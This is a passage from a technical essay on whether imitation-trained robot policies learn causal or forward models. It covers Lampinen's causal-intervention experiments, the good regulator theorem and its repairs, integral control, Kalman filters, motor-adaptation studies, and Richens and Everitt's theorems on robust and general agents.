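Because of such arguments, some researchers, including Pearl, have doubted that a system trained passively on recorded data can reason about the effects of actions. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a setting where cloned agents did reason about those effects.

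In each episode, a new random network of causes linked five variables, A to E. The agent first had five turns, and on each it could set one variable to 4 or −4 and observe the others. It then had to make a named variable as large as possible. The expert set every variable once, worked out the links and chose the best intervention. The agent learned only to predict the expert's actions. In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to raise E.

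The agent earned close to the maximum reward in these tests. Its choices matched the expert's significantly more often than those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had given the highest value or picking the variable most correlated with E. In a second version, five of the ten variables were marked as relevant, and the agent experimented correctly on combinations it had never seen an expert test.

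Through pure imitation, these agents learned how to use experimental results to make choices, but they learned the particular consequences while acting. An agent had to discover D's effect on E by intervening during the current episode, since observing the variables was not enough. It then had to rely on memory to use what it had found.

The experiment's design helped the agent in several ways. The recordings contained interventions and their outcomes, the agent's input marked which variable it had just set, and its memory covered the whole episode. The expert data were effectively unlimited and drew on 1,277 causal structures, and the agent had only ten possible actions. In a harder task, agents saw pixels and had to discover which feature of an object earned a reward. They learned and generalized less readily unless they were also trained to predict verbal explanations of what had happened.

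Lampinen and colleagues present their result as complementary to that of Ortega and colleagues, and both can be right because the two experts had different information. The expert with the boxes knew where the prize was before acting. The expert with the five variables began each episode knowing no more than the agent, experimented in an order that did not depend on the hidden links, and based its final choice on results the agent could also see. Its actions carried no private information, so imitating them created no false evidence. Passive learning runs into that problem when demonstrators act on information missing from the recording.

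Robot demonstrators usually know how to do the task, but they can be put in the position of Lampinen and colleagues' expert. For *MEM*, Torne and colleagues recorded people opening fridges with a remote-controlled robot without knowing which side the door opened on, so the recordings included failed pulls followed by successful ones. After training on these recordings, π0.6 with memory learned to change sides when a pull failed, while the version without memory tended to get stuck. The robot's next action depended on the result of its last one, but a rule such as "if pulling on this side failed, try the other" would be enough to produce this behavior. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge about consequences than the tests on new causal links.

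### Policies that see only the present

A strictly reactive policy, which takes a single observation as input, largely avoids the copycat problem. Wen and colleagues say their own single-observation clones avoid it because they cannot infer the previous action. Such a policy also can't build up false evidence over twenty pulls of a lever, since it keeps no record of them.

Past actions can still leave traces in the present observation, as the brake light did in a single image. Guo and colleagues cite driving policies that receive the car's speed and learn that a stopped car stays stopped. π0.5 also receives the speed of its wheeled base. Joint angles show where earlier commands have brought the arm, so the network may be able to infer from them how far the arm is through a recorded movement.

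In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how much a policy relies on that information. They trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high, then changed the table's height. The policy's outputs were movements relative to the gripper's current position, so the same movements could work at any height. The results table gives successes out of 30.

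| Information about the robot's own pose | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given as usual | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Given, but shifted by hand to match the new table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Given with random errors in height during training | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Left out | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Left out, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the pose acts as a shortcut to memorized trajectories. The results fit that account, since the images evidently contained enough information for the policy to handle the 72 cm table, but it failed to use that information when it also had the pose. The results would also fit a network that responds badly to unfamiliar pose values. Under either explanation, the policy was not using the pose to tell what its last movement had done.

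Reactive policies also pick up misleading cues unrelated to their own actions. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to find a cup by looking for the bowl that always stood beside it. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues masked parts of the camera image to see which ones changed a VLA's actions. They found that reliance on irrelevant parts predicted poor generalization.

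Action chunks bring back a little of the self-delusion problem. A flow-matching head that accurately reproduces the recordings makes the later commands in a chunk agree with the earlier ones. If operators lift full mugs slowly and empty ones quickly, and the camera cannot tell them apart, a chunk that happens to begin quickly will continue quickly, as if the first command had shown the mug to be empty. In π0.5 this can last at most a second before a new observation arrives. The same consistency helps when the choice is arbitrary, such as which side of an obstacle to pass.

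Lampinen and colleagues' agents could try something, remember the result and choose differently because of it. A reactive policy has no history, so it also cannot do this unless the result is still visible. A closed fridge, for example, looks much the same after a failed pull as it did before. Any forward model in such a policy must already be in its weights when the task begins.

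## Whether good control requires a model: control theory and motor neuroscience

Many control theorists and neuroscientists have held that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. If they are right, a cloned policy that works must have learned a model during training, even though the training loss measures only its actions. The classic theorems prove something like this, but "model" means something different in each, and it is rarely a forward model, which predicts what an action will do.

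### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim is the title of Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). In their setup, a system's state s is drawn from a fixed probability distribution. A regulator responds with an action r, possibly at random, with probabilities p(r | s). A fixed function ψ(r, s) gives the outcome z. The regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are. To keep the proof simple, Conant and Ashby assume that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

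Suppose a robot takes plates from a conveyor. It holds a plate if it grips the rim and drops it if it grips the base. If it picks between the two grips at random, half the plates fall, and the entropy of the outcomes is one bit. Choosing the rim nine times in ten lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits, and always choosing it lowers the entropy to zero. Conant and Ashby prove that an optimal regulator never produces two different outcomes from the same state, because shifting probability towards one of them would reduce the entropy. The robot may still alternate between two grips that both work, but using only one of them would give the same outcomes. The simplest optimal regulator therefore uses one action per state, so its action is a function of the state, r = h(s).

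The "model" is this function, which maps each state of the system to an action by the regulator. Conant and Ashby accept that other regulators can do equally well without being models, but call them unnecessarily complex.

The proof allows h to be constant. If the conveyor brings both plates and bowls, and a suction cup holds either, the simplest optimal robot does the same thing every time, and its "model" carries no information about the object. A robot that drops everything also achieves low entropy, because its outcomes are just as predictable. A lookup policy already has the form r = h(s), so the theorem gives no reason to expect a clone to contain anything more than a lookup. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, an online commentary, calls the result correct but trivial.

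### Two repairs

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) adds a condition under which a regulator must build an internal model. The regulator first makes an observation X and stores a summary M of it. It then receives a second input Y, which determines what counts as a good outcome, and must choose its action using only M and Y. If the possible Ys are so varied that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different actions for at least one Y, then M must distinguish all those beliefs. If M also contains nothing unnecessary, it is equivalent to P(S | X), the probability distribution over states of the system given the observation.

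A robot is in this position if it looks around a kitchen, loses its camera and only then hears which object to fetch. It must already have stored where everything is. A reactive policy doesn't need to store this, because it receives the image and the instruction together and can ignore anything irrelevant to the instruction.

In Wentworth's theorem, "model" means a belief about the state of the system. It need not include the effects of actions, since a table could supply the right action for each M and Y. It must include them only when they are themselves uncertain. For example, if a controller might be driving either of the two carts described earlier, and has to watch the cart move before it learns the target, M must record which cart it is. A clone trained only in World 1 never faces that uncertainty. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this line of work to outcomes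 that depend partly on chance.

The more recent repair applies to every successful regulator, but at a price. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, describe an agent whose internal state determines its action and changes with each sensor reading. The agent and its environment together count as regulated if there is a non-empty set R of joint states, all of them acceptable, that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then assign a belief to each internal state x, namely that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

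ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs assigned this way always change consistently. Someone who started with the belief ψ(x), took the agent's action and saw its sensor reading could validly move to the next belief, if they were allowed to forget some details.

Suppose, for example, that a thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree per step when heated and cools by one degree per step otherwise. The thermostat heats until the room reaches 23 °C, then stays off until it falls to 20 °C. Once this cycle is running, the room is at 20, 21 or 22 °C whenever the thermostat is on, and at 21, 22 or 23 °C whenever it is off. An observer can treat those ranges as the thermostat's beliefs about the temperature, and these beliefs will always update correctly. But the rule that heating adds one degree comes from the observer's description of the room, since the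 thermostat itself has only one switch and two thresholds.

Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that, in their theory, a model depends as much on the observer as on the system, and that it can be trivial. Even a doorstop counts as having a model, which consists of a single unchanging belief. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Allowing trivial models lets their theory cover the many simple robots, like those Brooks favored, that do their jobs with no apparent model.

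They also note that the environment in the theorem need not be the real one. An agent that could regulate some other environment can also be interpreted as having a model of that environment. The cart's clone, u = −0.5x, brings the cart to the mark in both World 1 and World 2, so an observer may credit it with a model of either, even though u = 1 would have different effects in the two worlds. This interpretation is weaker than recovering a forward model from behavior, because the observer has to supply the dynamics instead of extracting them. Later theorems about agents with many goals concern recovering the model itself.

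### Models of the disturbance

Control engineering has a more demanding result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. If a controller drives the error to zero for every disturbance of a certain class, and still does so when the properties of the controlled system change slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances.

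The simplest case is a constant disturbance. Take the cart in World 1 and add a steady wind that moves it by d at every step:

x' = x + 2u + d.

The rule u = −0.5x now gives x' = d, so with d = 0.2 the cart always ends up 0.2 from the mark. An engineer who knows the wind can add a fixed correction, u = −0.5x − 0.1, and the error disappears. But if the motor weakens, so that one unit of action moves the cart by 1.5 instead of 2, the cart settles about 0.07 from the mark.

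An integral controller keeps a running total q of past errors, q' = q + x, and uses it in the command:

u = −x − 0.5q.

The cart starts on the mark with q = 0, and the wind pushes it to 0.2. The controller outputs −0.2, which returns the cart to the mark, and q becomes 0.2. From then on, the controller outputs −0.1 at every step, which exactly cancels the wind. The total q can stop changing only when x = 0, so the cart can settle only on the mark. With the weaker motor, q settles at about 0.27 instead, and the error is still zero.

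The "internal model" here is the running total. A constant wind follows the rule d' = d, and the total follows the same rule, q' = q, once the error is zero. To cancel a wind that rises and falls like a sine wave, the controller would need an oscillator of the same frequency.

This is a limited model of the wind. If b is the distance that one unit of action moves the cart, q settles at 2d/b, so a total of 0.2 could come from a wind of 0.2 with the original motor or a wind of 0.1 with a motor half as strong. No part of the controller represents what u = 1 would do at x = 1.

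The general theory has the same restriction to disturbances. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind Hepburn and Wonham's later, more abstract version. One is that the environment generating the disturbances receives no input from the controller, so the controller models something its actions cannot affect. Another is that the controller stops depending on what it senses once the system reaches its target. Baltieri and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, since a controller that must keep noise within a margin has to keep reacting.

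They find it even harder to justify also assuming that each settled state of the environment goes with exactly one settled state of the whole system. Without that assumption, they still prove that the controller is a simplified copy of the whole system, including the part it controls. That copy reflects the controller's own effects only during the behavior the system settles into, so it has the same gap as on-policy prediction.

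A strictly reactive policy cannot implement integral control, because it keeps no running total of past errors. If the wind's effects don't show in the camera images, the policy will settle off target, unless its demonstrators always faced the same wind and it learned a fixed correction from them.

### Modeling at design time and at run time

An integral controller can respond only after an error has occurred. Conant and Ashby thought this inferior to responding to the causes of error, and gave the example of a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Sensors in its skin detect the cold and the cow generates more heat, so the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. A fixed link from cold skin to more heat would produce this apparent foresight, and evolution could have supplied that link without giving the cow any prediction of its own temperature.

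Engineers routinely do something similar. To design the rule u = −0.5x, an engineer needs the cart's dynamics, a = 1 and b = 2, to compute the gain −a/b. The installed controller then only multiplies x by −0.5, without using the model.

A controller with a Kalman filter, by contrast, uses a forward model every time it acts. The filter maintains an estimate x̂ of a position that it can measure only with noise. At each step it predicts where the last command should have taken the cart, and then moves the prediction some of the way towards the new reading y:

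prediction = a·x̂ + b·u

new estimate = prediction + L·(y − prediction).

The constant L is larger when the readings are more reliable. Suppose L is 0.25, the estimate is 1 and the command is −0.5. The prediction is then 0. If the camera reads 0.4, the new estimate is 0.1 and the next command is −0.05. With the stored b changed from 2 to 1, the prediction becomes 0.5, the new estimate 0.475 and the next command about −0.24. A larger predicted distance produces a stronger correction, so this forward model meets the definition of being used in control.

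A clone of this controller need not contain the forward model. As long as every command follows u = −Kx̂, one can substitute that rule into the filter:

new estimate = (1 − L)(a − bK)·x̂ + L·y.

The dynamics now appear only as a − bK, the same combination that made the two carts indistinguishable. For this cart, a − bK is zero, so the new estimate is 0.25y and the command is −0.125y. A clone could reproduce every action by multiplying the camera reading by −0.125.

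The two controllers behave differently when something else chooses the action. Suppose an operator overrides the command with u = 0.5 while the estimate is 1. The filter receives the command that was actually sent and predicts a position of 2. If the camera then reads 2.4, the estimate becomes 2.1 and the next command is −1.05, which takes the cart close to the mark. The clone outputs −0.3, which leaves the cart far from it.

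In behavior cloning, the human operator does the modeling that an engineer would otherwise do. The cloned policy can learn suitable responses that came from this modeling without being able to do the modeling itself.

### Efference copy

To predict the effect of a command, a controller needs to know what the command was, and neuroscientists have long thought that the brain copies its motor commands for this purpose. When people move their eyes, the world seems to stay still even though the image sweeps across the retina, but it seems to jump when they press gently on the side of an eyeball. The usual explanation is that the brain sends a copy of each eye-movement command, called an efference copy, to areas that process vision, where a forward model uses it to predict how the image will shift so that the brain can discount that shift. Pressing on the eye moves it without an eye-movement command,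 so there is no copy to predict from. The same mechanism could help the brain track a moving arm, because sensory feedback arrives too late to guide fast movements by itself.

A forward model used for tracking, like the Kalman filter, needs a stored estimate and the last command. Most reactive robot policies have neither, because they see only the current observation. Such a policy could still use a forward model within a single pass, for instance while producing a chunk of actions. Adding past commands to the policy's input is an obvious remedy, but in the studies of causal confusion it led policies to copy their previous actions.

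### Whether people learn movements through a forward model

Forward models are also central to a popular account of motor learning. When a movement goes wrong, the brain is thought to compare what it predicted with what happened, correct the forward model, and use it to choose better commands. In the rival account, the error changes the commands directly, without involving a forward model, so learning is closer to adjusting a reactive policy.

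The two accounts are hard to tell apart in ordinary experiments, where a computer rotates the cursor that shows people where their hand is going. They make different predictions when the cursor is mirror-reversed. Suppose the target is 10° to the right, and after each error a learner automatically shifts the hand by a tenth of that error, in the direction that would normally reduce it.

| Attempt | Hand, with cursor rotated 20° left | Error | Hand, with cursor mirrored | Error |
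|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | 20° | 10° | 20° |
| 2 | 12° | 18° | 12° | 22° |
| 3 | 13.8° | 16.2° | 14.2° | 24.2° |

On the first attempt, the cursor goes 10° left in both cases, so the learner makes the same correction. Under rotation it helps, and in the mirror it makes the error larger. A forward model that can represent the reversal would eventually predict that moving the hand left sends the cursor right, and the learner could then choose correctly. (A forward model that could represent only a constant shift would also go wrong at first.)

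Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2020), in *Implicit adaptation is driven by direct policy updates rather than forward-model-based learning*, used this difference to study implicit adaptation, the part of motor learning that occurs without any deliberate change of aim. The journal version, published in 2021, reports three experiments with 47 people. Implicit adaptation in the mirror made errors larger, and its pattern over time and across targets fitted direct policy updates rather than learning through a forward model. The researchers accept that the brain uses forward models to track the body, and dispute only that implicit adaptation uses them to choose movements.

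Practice does not seem to correct the problem quickly. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, Wilterson and Taylor (2021) trained people for five consecutive days and separated deliberate re-aiming from implicit adaptation. Among the 12 people who practiced with a mirror reversal, the implicit response remained unsuited to the task and varied widely. In *Implicit processes do not contribute to learning to reach in small mirror...*, Heirani Moghaddam, Cressman and Manson (2026) compared a 20° rotation with a mirror reversal of similar size in 42 people and found no implicit contribution to learning the reversal.

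Other results make it harder to rule out prediction. Szarka, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*, had people control a cursor by pushing on a handle that could not move. Participants adapted implicitly even though the hand stayed in place, which suggests that a prediction based on the outgoing command contributes to the error signal. Learning would then use a forward model, but this doesn't show that the brain plans movements with it. Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment*, offer another explanation, that people adapt to realign the felt position of the hand with the goal. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, argue that implicit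 adaptation has several components with different functions. If so, evidence about one component need not apply to the others.

Haith has since extended the direct approach to skills that people acquire by practice. *Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning as a General Theory of Practice-Based Motor Skill Learning* (Haith, 2026) derives rules for adjusting the average and the variability of motor commands, and tests them in simulations of data from three earlier experiments.

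Even direct updating requires the learner to know which way the cursor moves when the command changes, so that it can turn an error in the cursor's position into a better command. Researchers call the derivative of the error with respect to the command, ∂e/∂u, the sensitivity derivative. It is a small part of a forward model, and the mirror reverses its sign. *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives* (2010) reports that people can learn the new sign. After training with reversed feedback, they often corrected their reaches in the right direction from the start when the target jumped.

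Behavior cloning does not need even this fragment. Its loss compares the policy's command with the demonstrator's, so the error is already expressed as a command, and the optimizer can reduce it without computing how a command affects the cursor. If people who had learned to reach accurately in the mirror recorded demonstrations, a clone could learn to do the same without anyone, or anything in the training procedure, estimating which way the cursor would move.

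## The theorem that robust agents learn causal models

The good regulator theorem implies little about what a policy must know, partly because a fixed rule can be enough to control a system that never changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, study agents that keep performing well when their environment changes. They prove that anyone who knows how such an agent would act after each of a large set of changes can work out the causal structure of its environment. They describe the result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. It holds whatever the agent's training or architecture, so it would apply to any cloned policy that met its conditions.

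### Environments, shifts and regret

Suppose a robot clears mugs from a counter. Wet mugs belong on the drying rack and dry ones in the cupboard, but the robot cannot see or feel whether a mug is wet. Someone has just washed half of the mugs. A washed mug is wet with probability 0.8, and an unwashed one with probability 0.1.

A causal Bayesian network describes this environment with a graph and a set of probabilities. The graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Here there is a single arrow, from "washed" to "wet". Each variable also has a table of probabilities given its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The probability of a complete state is the product of the entries in these tables:

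P(washed, wet) = P(washed) · P(wet | washed).

When an intervention sets a variable from outside, that variable's table drops out of the product. If rain blows in and wets every mug, for example, the share of washed mugs is still one half.

Richens and Everitt represent changes in the environment, which they call shifts, as local interventions. A local intervention replaces each value v of a variable with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. Examples are drying every mug, moving every mug 5 cm to the left, and making wet mugs dry and dry mugs wet. A mixture picks one of several local interventions at random, with fixed probabilities. Mixtures can give a variable any distribution.

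The agent's task consists of a decision D, a utility U and the environment's variables. The agent sees some of these variables, written pa_D, and its policy π(d | pa_D) gives the probability of each decision. The utility is a known function, here 1 if the mug goes to the right place and 0 otherwise. The regret δ is the gap between the agent's expected utility and the best achievable. If someone washes every mug, always choosing the rack has an expected utility of 0.8 and tossing a coin has 0.5, so tossing a coin has a regret of 0.3.

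Two assumptions restrict the tasks. Under Assumption 1, the decision must not affect any environment variable that affects the utility. Putting a mug in the cupboard satisfies this, because it doesn't change whether the mug was wet. Under Assumption 2, some changes in the environment must change the best policy. Otherwise an agent could be robust without knowing anything about its environment.

### The three theorems

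Let Σ be the set of all mixtures of local interventions on the environment's variables, and π_σ the agent's policy after the shift σ. The agent receives σ as an input but has no chance to retrain. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment and must make good decisions without first experimenting on the patients.

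Theorem 1 concerns perfect agents. For almost all environments that satisfy the two assumptions, the optimal policies π*_σ for every σ in Σ determine the graph and all the probabilities for the variables that directly or indirectly affect the utility. The exceptions are exact coincidences. For example, a variable might affect the spread of the utility but never its average, so no optimal decision would depend on it. Such coincidences have probability zero if the environment's probabilities and utilities are drawn from a smooth distribution.

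Theorem 2 allows for mistakes. Suppose that for every σ in Σ,

E[U under π_σ] ≥ E[U under π*_σ] − δ.

The policies then determine an approximate network, whose probabilities P' satisfy

|P'(v | pa) − P(v | pa)| ≤ γ(δ)

for every variable v with parents pa. The error bound γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero, and it grows linearly while δ is small.

Theorem 3 proves the converse, that a good causal model is also sufficient for this kind of robustness. Given a network whose probabilities are off by at most a small ε, one can compute low-regret policies for any utility that depends on the network's variables, and for an even broader class of shifts. The regret grows linearly with ε.

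### Reading a probability off a decision

The proof of Theorem 1 is a procedure for recovering the network from the agent's decisions. An outsider can carry it out knowing the utility function and the list of variables, but none of the probabilities or the arrows between the environment's variables.

With the mug robot, the outsider first announces that someone has washed every mug, and the robot chooses the rack. The outsider then announces that someone has dried every mug, and the robot chooses the cupboard. Next come mixtures, in which someone washes a mug with probability q and dries it with probability 1 − q. The probability that the mug is wet is now 0.8q. The best decision therefore switches from cupboard to rack where 0.8q = 0.5, at q = 0.625. The outsider doesn't know the 0.8, but can find the switch by trying many values of q, and then calculate

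P(wet | washed) = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

Other mixtures reveal the rest of the network.

| With probability q, someone | With probability 1 − q, someone | Decision switches at q = | Probability recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| washes the mug | dries it | 0.625 | P(wet given washed) = 0.8 |
| keeps it unwashed | wets it | 0.556 | P(wet given unwashed) = 0.1 |
| leaves it alone | wets it | 0.909 | P(wet) = 0.45 |

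Washing changes the probability that a mug is wet, so the outsider draws an arrow from "washed" to "wet". The three probabilities together also imply that half of the mugs are washed. In a larger network, the outsider starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their causes, one layer at a time. So a single decision can reveal relations between variables that the robot never observes.

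A robot with some regret may switch a little too early or too late. With δ = 0.05, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the outsider's estimate of P(wet | washed) will lie between 0.76 and 0.84. Doubling δ roughly doubles this range. At δ = 0.5 the outsider learns nothing from the decisions, because a coin toss meets that bound under every shift. As δ grows, the outsider misses weak causes first. If washing raised the probability of a wet mug only from 0.10 to 0.12, the ranges for the two estimates would overlap and the outsider would leave out the arrow. The recovered graph may therefore lack some true arrows, but it contains no false ones.

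Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden binary variables. They compared the recovered arrows and probabilities with the true ones and with random guesses, at different levels of regret. The results showed that the procedure can recover a network from decisions alone. The simulation started from policies that already met a regret bound, so it provides no evidence about whether training produces such policies.

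Richens and Everitt conclude that a robust agent must have learned a causal model, by which they mean that its policies contain the same information as one. An outsider recovers this information from the agent's behavior, and could do the same if the agent only looked up answers in a table. A LessWrong post titled *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* praises the result but objects to the term "world model", which suggests a part of the agent that it consults when it decides. The post points out that the outsider chooses the variables. Querying the same agent about different variables could yield a different network, so neither network has to match anything inside the agent. The post compares this with the classic theorem that recovers a utility function from consistent choices between bets, which doesn't show that the person choosing calculates utilities.

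### Actions that change the environment

Assumption 1 is a serious restriction for robotics. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that most control tasks violate it, because a controller's actions affect the utility by changing the state of the environment, and that their theorems do not cover Markov decision processes, the standard formalism for such tasks. So the theorems, as proved, are not about the effects of the agent's own actions. The network recovered from the mug robot describes washing and wetness, which the robot does not influence. The effect of putting a mug on the rack is part of the utility function, which the outsider knew from the start.

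A footnote in the paper suggests treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision and the total reward as the utility. This fits the required format, but the theorem still isn't about forward models. To satisfy Assumption 1, the utility function has to absorb every state that the policy influences, which leaves only things the robot cannot change, such as friction or the weight of a mug, as environment variables. The outsider would have to know in advance how much reward each policy earns at each level of friction, which already requires knowing the dynamics.

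Richens and Everitt expected that their proofs would extend to tasks where actions change the environment. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, agrees that the original assumption limits the result to a very small set of tasks. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version without it. ("Mediation" means that the decision affects the utility through the environment.)

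An earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, sets out the algorithm and its assumptions. Among other things, it assumes that the outsider already knows which variables the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities. In the paper's example, a controller observes the month, which affects the chance of rain, and decides whether to run a lawn sprinkler. It receives a reward for wet grass minus a penalty for using water. The outsider has to know how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass, and the algorithm then recovers how likely rain is in each month.

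The algorithm can also recover a decision's indirect effects. In another example, a decision affects a variable B, which may affect a variable A, and the utility depends on whether the decision matches A. The outsider knows how the decision affects B. When B is set to 0, the best decision switches at q = 5/7, which implies that A is then 0 with probability 0.7. Similarly, an outsider who knew how a robot's commands move its gripper could recover how the gripper moves a mug.

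A sequential version comes closest to recovering a full forward model. It applies to tasks with repeated decisions in which the agent may see only part of the state. Ceriscioli and Mohan take two successive steps and treat the earlier action as one more environment variable. The algorithm then recovers how the next state depends on the present state and the action, P(s' | s, a), without the outsider knowing this beforehand. (The outsider still has to know any effects an action has within its own time step.)

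The conditions are correspondingly harder to meet. The policy must choose the best action for the later step under every mixture of local interventions. Because the earlier action now counts as part of the environment, this includes cases where something other than the policy chose that action. The Kalman filter described earlier handled such an override well, but its clone did not. The workshop paper also requires the policy to be exactly optimal and leaves policies with some regret to later work. It assumes discrete variables, and the computation grows exponentially with their number. In AIhub's interview *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), Ceriscioli said the algorithm mainly serves as part of a proof and that no version is yet usable in practice.

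*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) derives P(s' | s, a) from an agent's success at many different goals rather than its robustness to shifts.

### Whether a cloned policy meets the conditions

For the theorem to apply, a cloned robot policy would need low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable. Raising or lowering a table is a single local intervention, and it made π0 fail in the pen-holder experiment when the policy received its own pose as usual. The requirement also covers arbitrary changes to friction, weight, lighting and the camera image, in any combination and with any probabilities.

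The theorem also assumes that the agent is told which shift has occurred, as the mug robot is. A cloned policy such as a VLA receives only its observations and an instruction. The LessWrong post calls being told about the shift an unnatural input, since it works like a sense organ located outside the world. Richens and Everitt respond that adapting to an unannounced shift is harder than adapting to an announced one, so any agent that can do it must also have learned the model.

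That argument is valid, but it doesn't apply to a strictly reactive policy. Suppose the mug robot could sense wetness directly and nothing could distort the reading. The fixed rule "wet to the rack, dry to the cupboard" would then be best under every shift, so Assumption 2 would fail and the theorem would not apply. Now suppose the robot has only a camera, in which wet mugs normally look shiny. One possible shift makes every mug wet and shiny, and another makes every mug dry and shiny. A policy that sees only a shiny mug must treat both cases alike, so its regret is at least 0.5 in one of them, which is no better than a coin toss. A single mapping from observations to actions therefore either doesn't need the causal model or cannot be robust enough for the theorem to guarantee that the model can be recovered from it.

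A policy with memory might infer the shift from recent events. π0.6 did something like this when it tried the other side of a fridge door after a failed pull. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a systematic version, in which an agent tracks how likely each combination of state and shift is. That agent, however, plans with an explicit causal model. The paper therefore illustrates how such a model helps to detect shifts, but leaves open whether a policy could acquire one through imitation.

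For cloned policies, the theorem may be more useful as a requirement on training. Richens and Everitt point out that if a training method reliably produces robust policies, its training data and assumptions must be enough to identify the causal model. Where these are not enough, the policies will fail under some shift. The two carts described earlier show this, although they violate Assumption 1. Their recordings are identical, but if each clone is on the mark and is told that a wind is about to push it by 0.2, the right command is −0.1 in World 1 and −0.2 in World 2. No method that learns only from the recordings can get both right, though pretraining might supply the missing knowledge.

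### What partial robustness implies

A policy may not need to be robust to every shift to have some causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to reveal a less complete causal model, but they do not prove this.

The mug robot shows why this is plausible. Suppose it performs well only when told that someone has washed all the mugs or none of them. It chooses the rack in the first case and the cupboard in the second. An outsider can conclude that washing leaves a mug wet more than half the time and that unwashed mugs are usually dry, which is a crude causal model. If the robot also correctly chooses the rack when someone has dried 30% of the washed mugs and the cupboard when someone has dried 40%, the outsider can place P(wet | washed) between 0.71 and 0.83. Each additional shift the robot handles correctly can narrow the range.

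The shifts are informative only because they call for different decisions, and many successes of robot policies don't involve such shifts. Without pose information, for example, π0 could cope with a lower table by making the same movements relative to the gripper. π0.5 can make a bed in an unfamiliar home partly because its cameras show where the bed is, and the same mapping from images to actions may suit many bedrooms. This robustness is valuable, but it requires a policy to ignore irrelevant differences, which it can do without representing what its actions cause. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes the related point that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never require.

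Shifts that change what the robot should do would be more informative. For example, a tester could make a mug slippery, let one failed lift reveal this to the policy, and check whether it then grips harder. Consistent success across many levels of slipperiness would be evidence that the policy's behavior reflects how grip force affects slipping. But neither theorem guarantees that an outsider could recover this relation from the policy. Richens and Everitt's bound allows some regret but excludes tasks where the grip affects the mug. Ceriscioli and Mohan's result covers such tasks but requires a policy that is optimal under every shift. A cloned policy is at best roughly optimal under some of them.

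## The theorem that general agents contain a predictive model

An agent's success at many different goals in a single environment can also reveal what information it has about that environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who queries a sufficiently capable agent about enough goals can work out P(s' | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s', for every action and pair of states. Together, these probabilities form a complete forward model. Working them out requires no prior knowledge of the dynamics. Unlike Richens and Everitt's original theorem about shifts, this one allows the agent's actions to change the environment.

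Richens and colleagues cite π0 as one of the agents that handle many tasks without an explicit model, and ask whether such agents have avoided learning one. Their theorem, like the one about shifts, applies to any agent that meets its conditions, including one trained by imitation.

### States, goals and failure rates

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The chance of moving from state s to state s' after action a is always the same, however the agent got to s. The agent sees the state exactly, and it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. Such an environment is called a communicating controlled Markov process.

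A simple goal specifies which states or actions are acceptable and whether one must occur now, at the next step or eventually. An agent achieves a composite goal by completing any one of several sequences of simple goals. The goal's depth, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The best option depends on how likely the repair is to fail and how likely the robot is to find an engineer, so a good robot's choice gives information about both probabilities.

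An agent has a failure rate of δ at depth n if, for every composite goal of depth n or less,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(the best possible agent succeeds).

With δ = 0.04, for example, an agent must succeed at least 48% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent achieves 50% of the time. The theorem also assumes the agent is deterministic, meaning it always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

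### Reading a probability off a choice

Suppose a mug stands on a marked spot, and one particular push tips it over with probability 0.3. An outsider who doesn't know this number gives the robot a composite goal with two options:

- turn the wrist left, then push the mug from the spot ten times, with the mug tipping over at most k times; or
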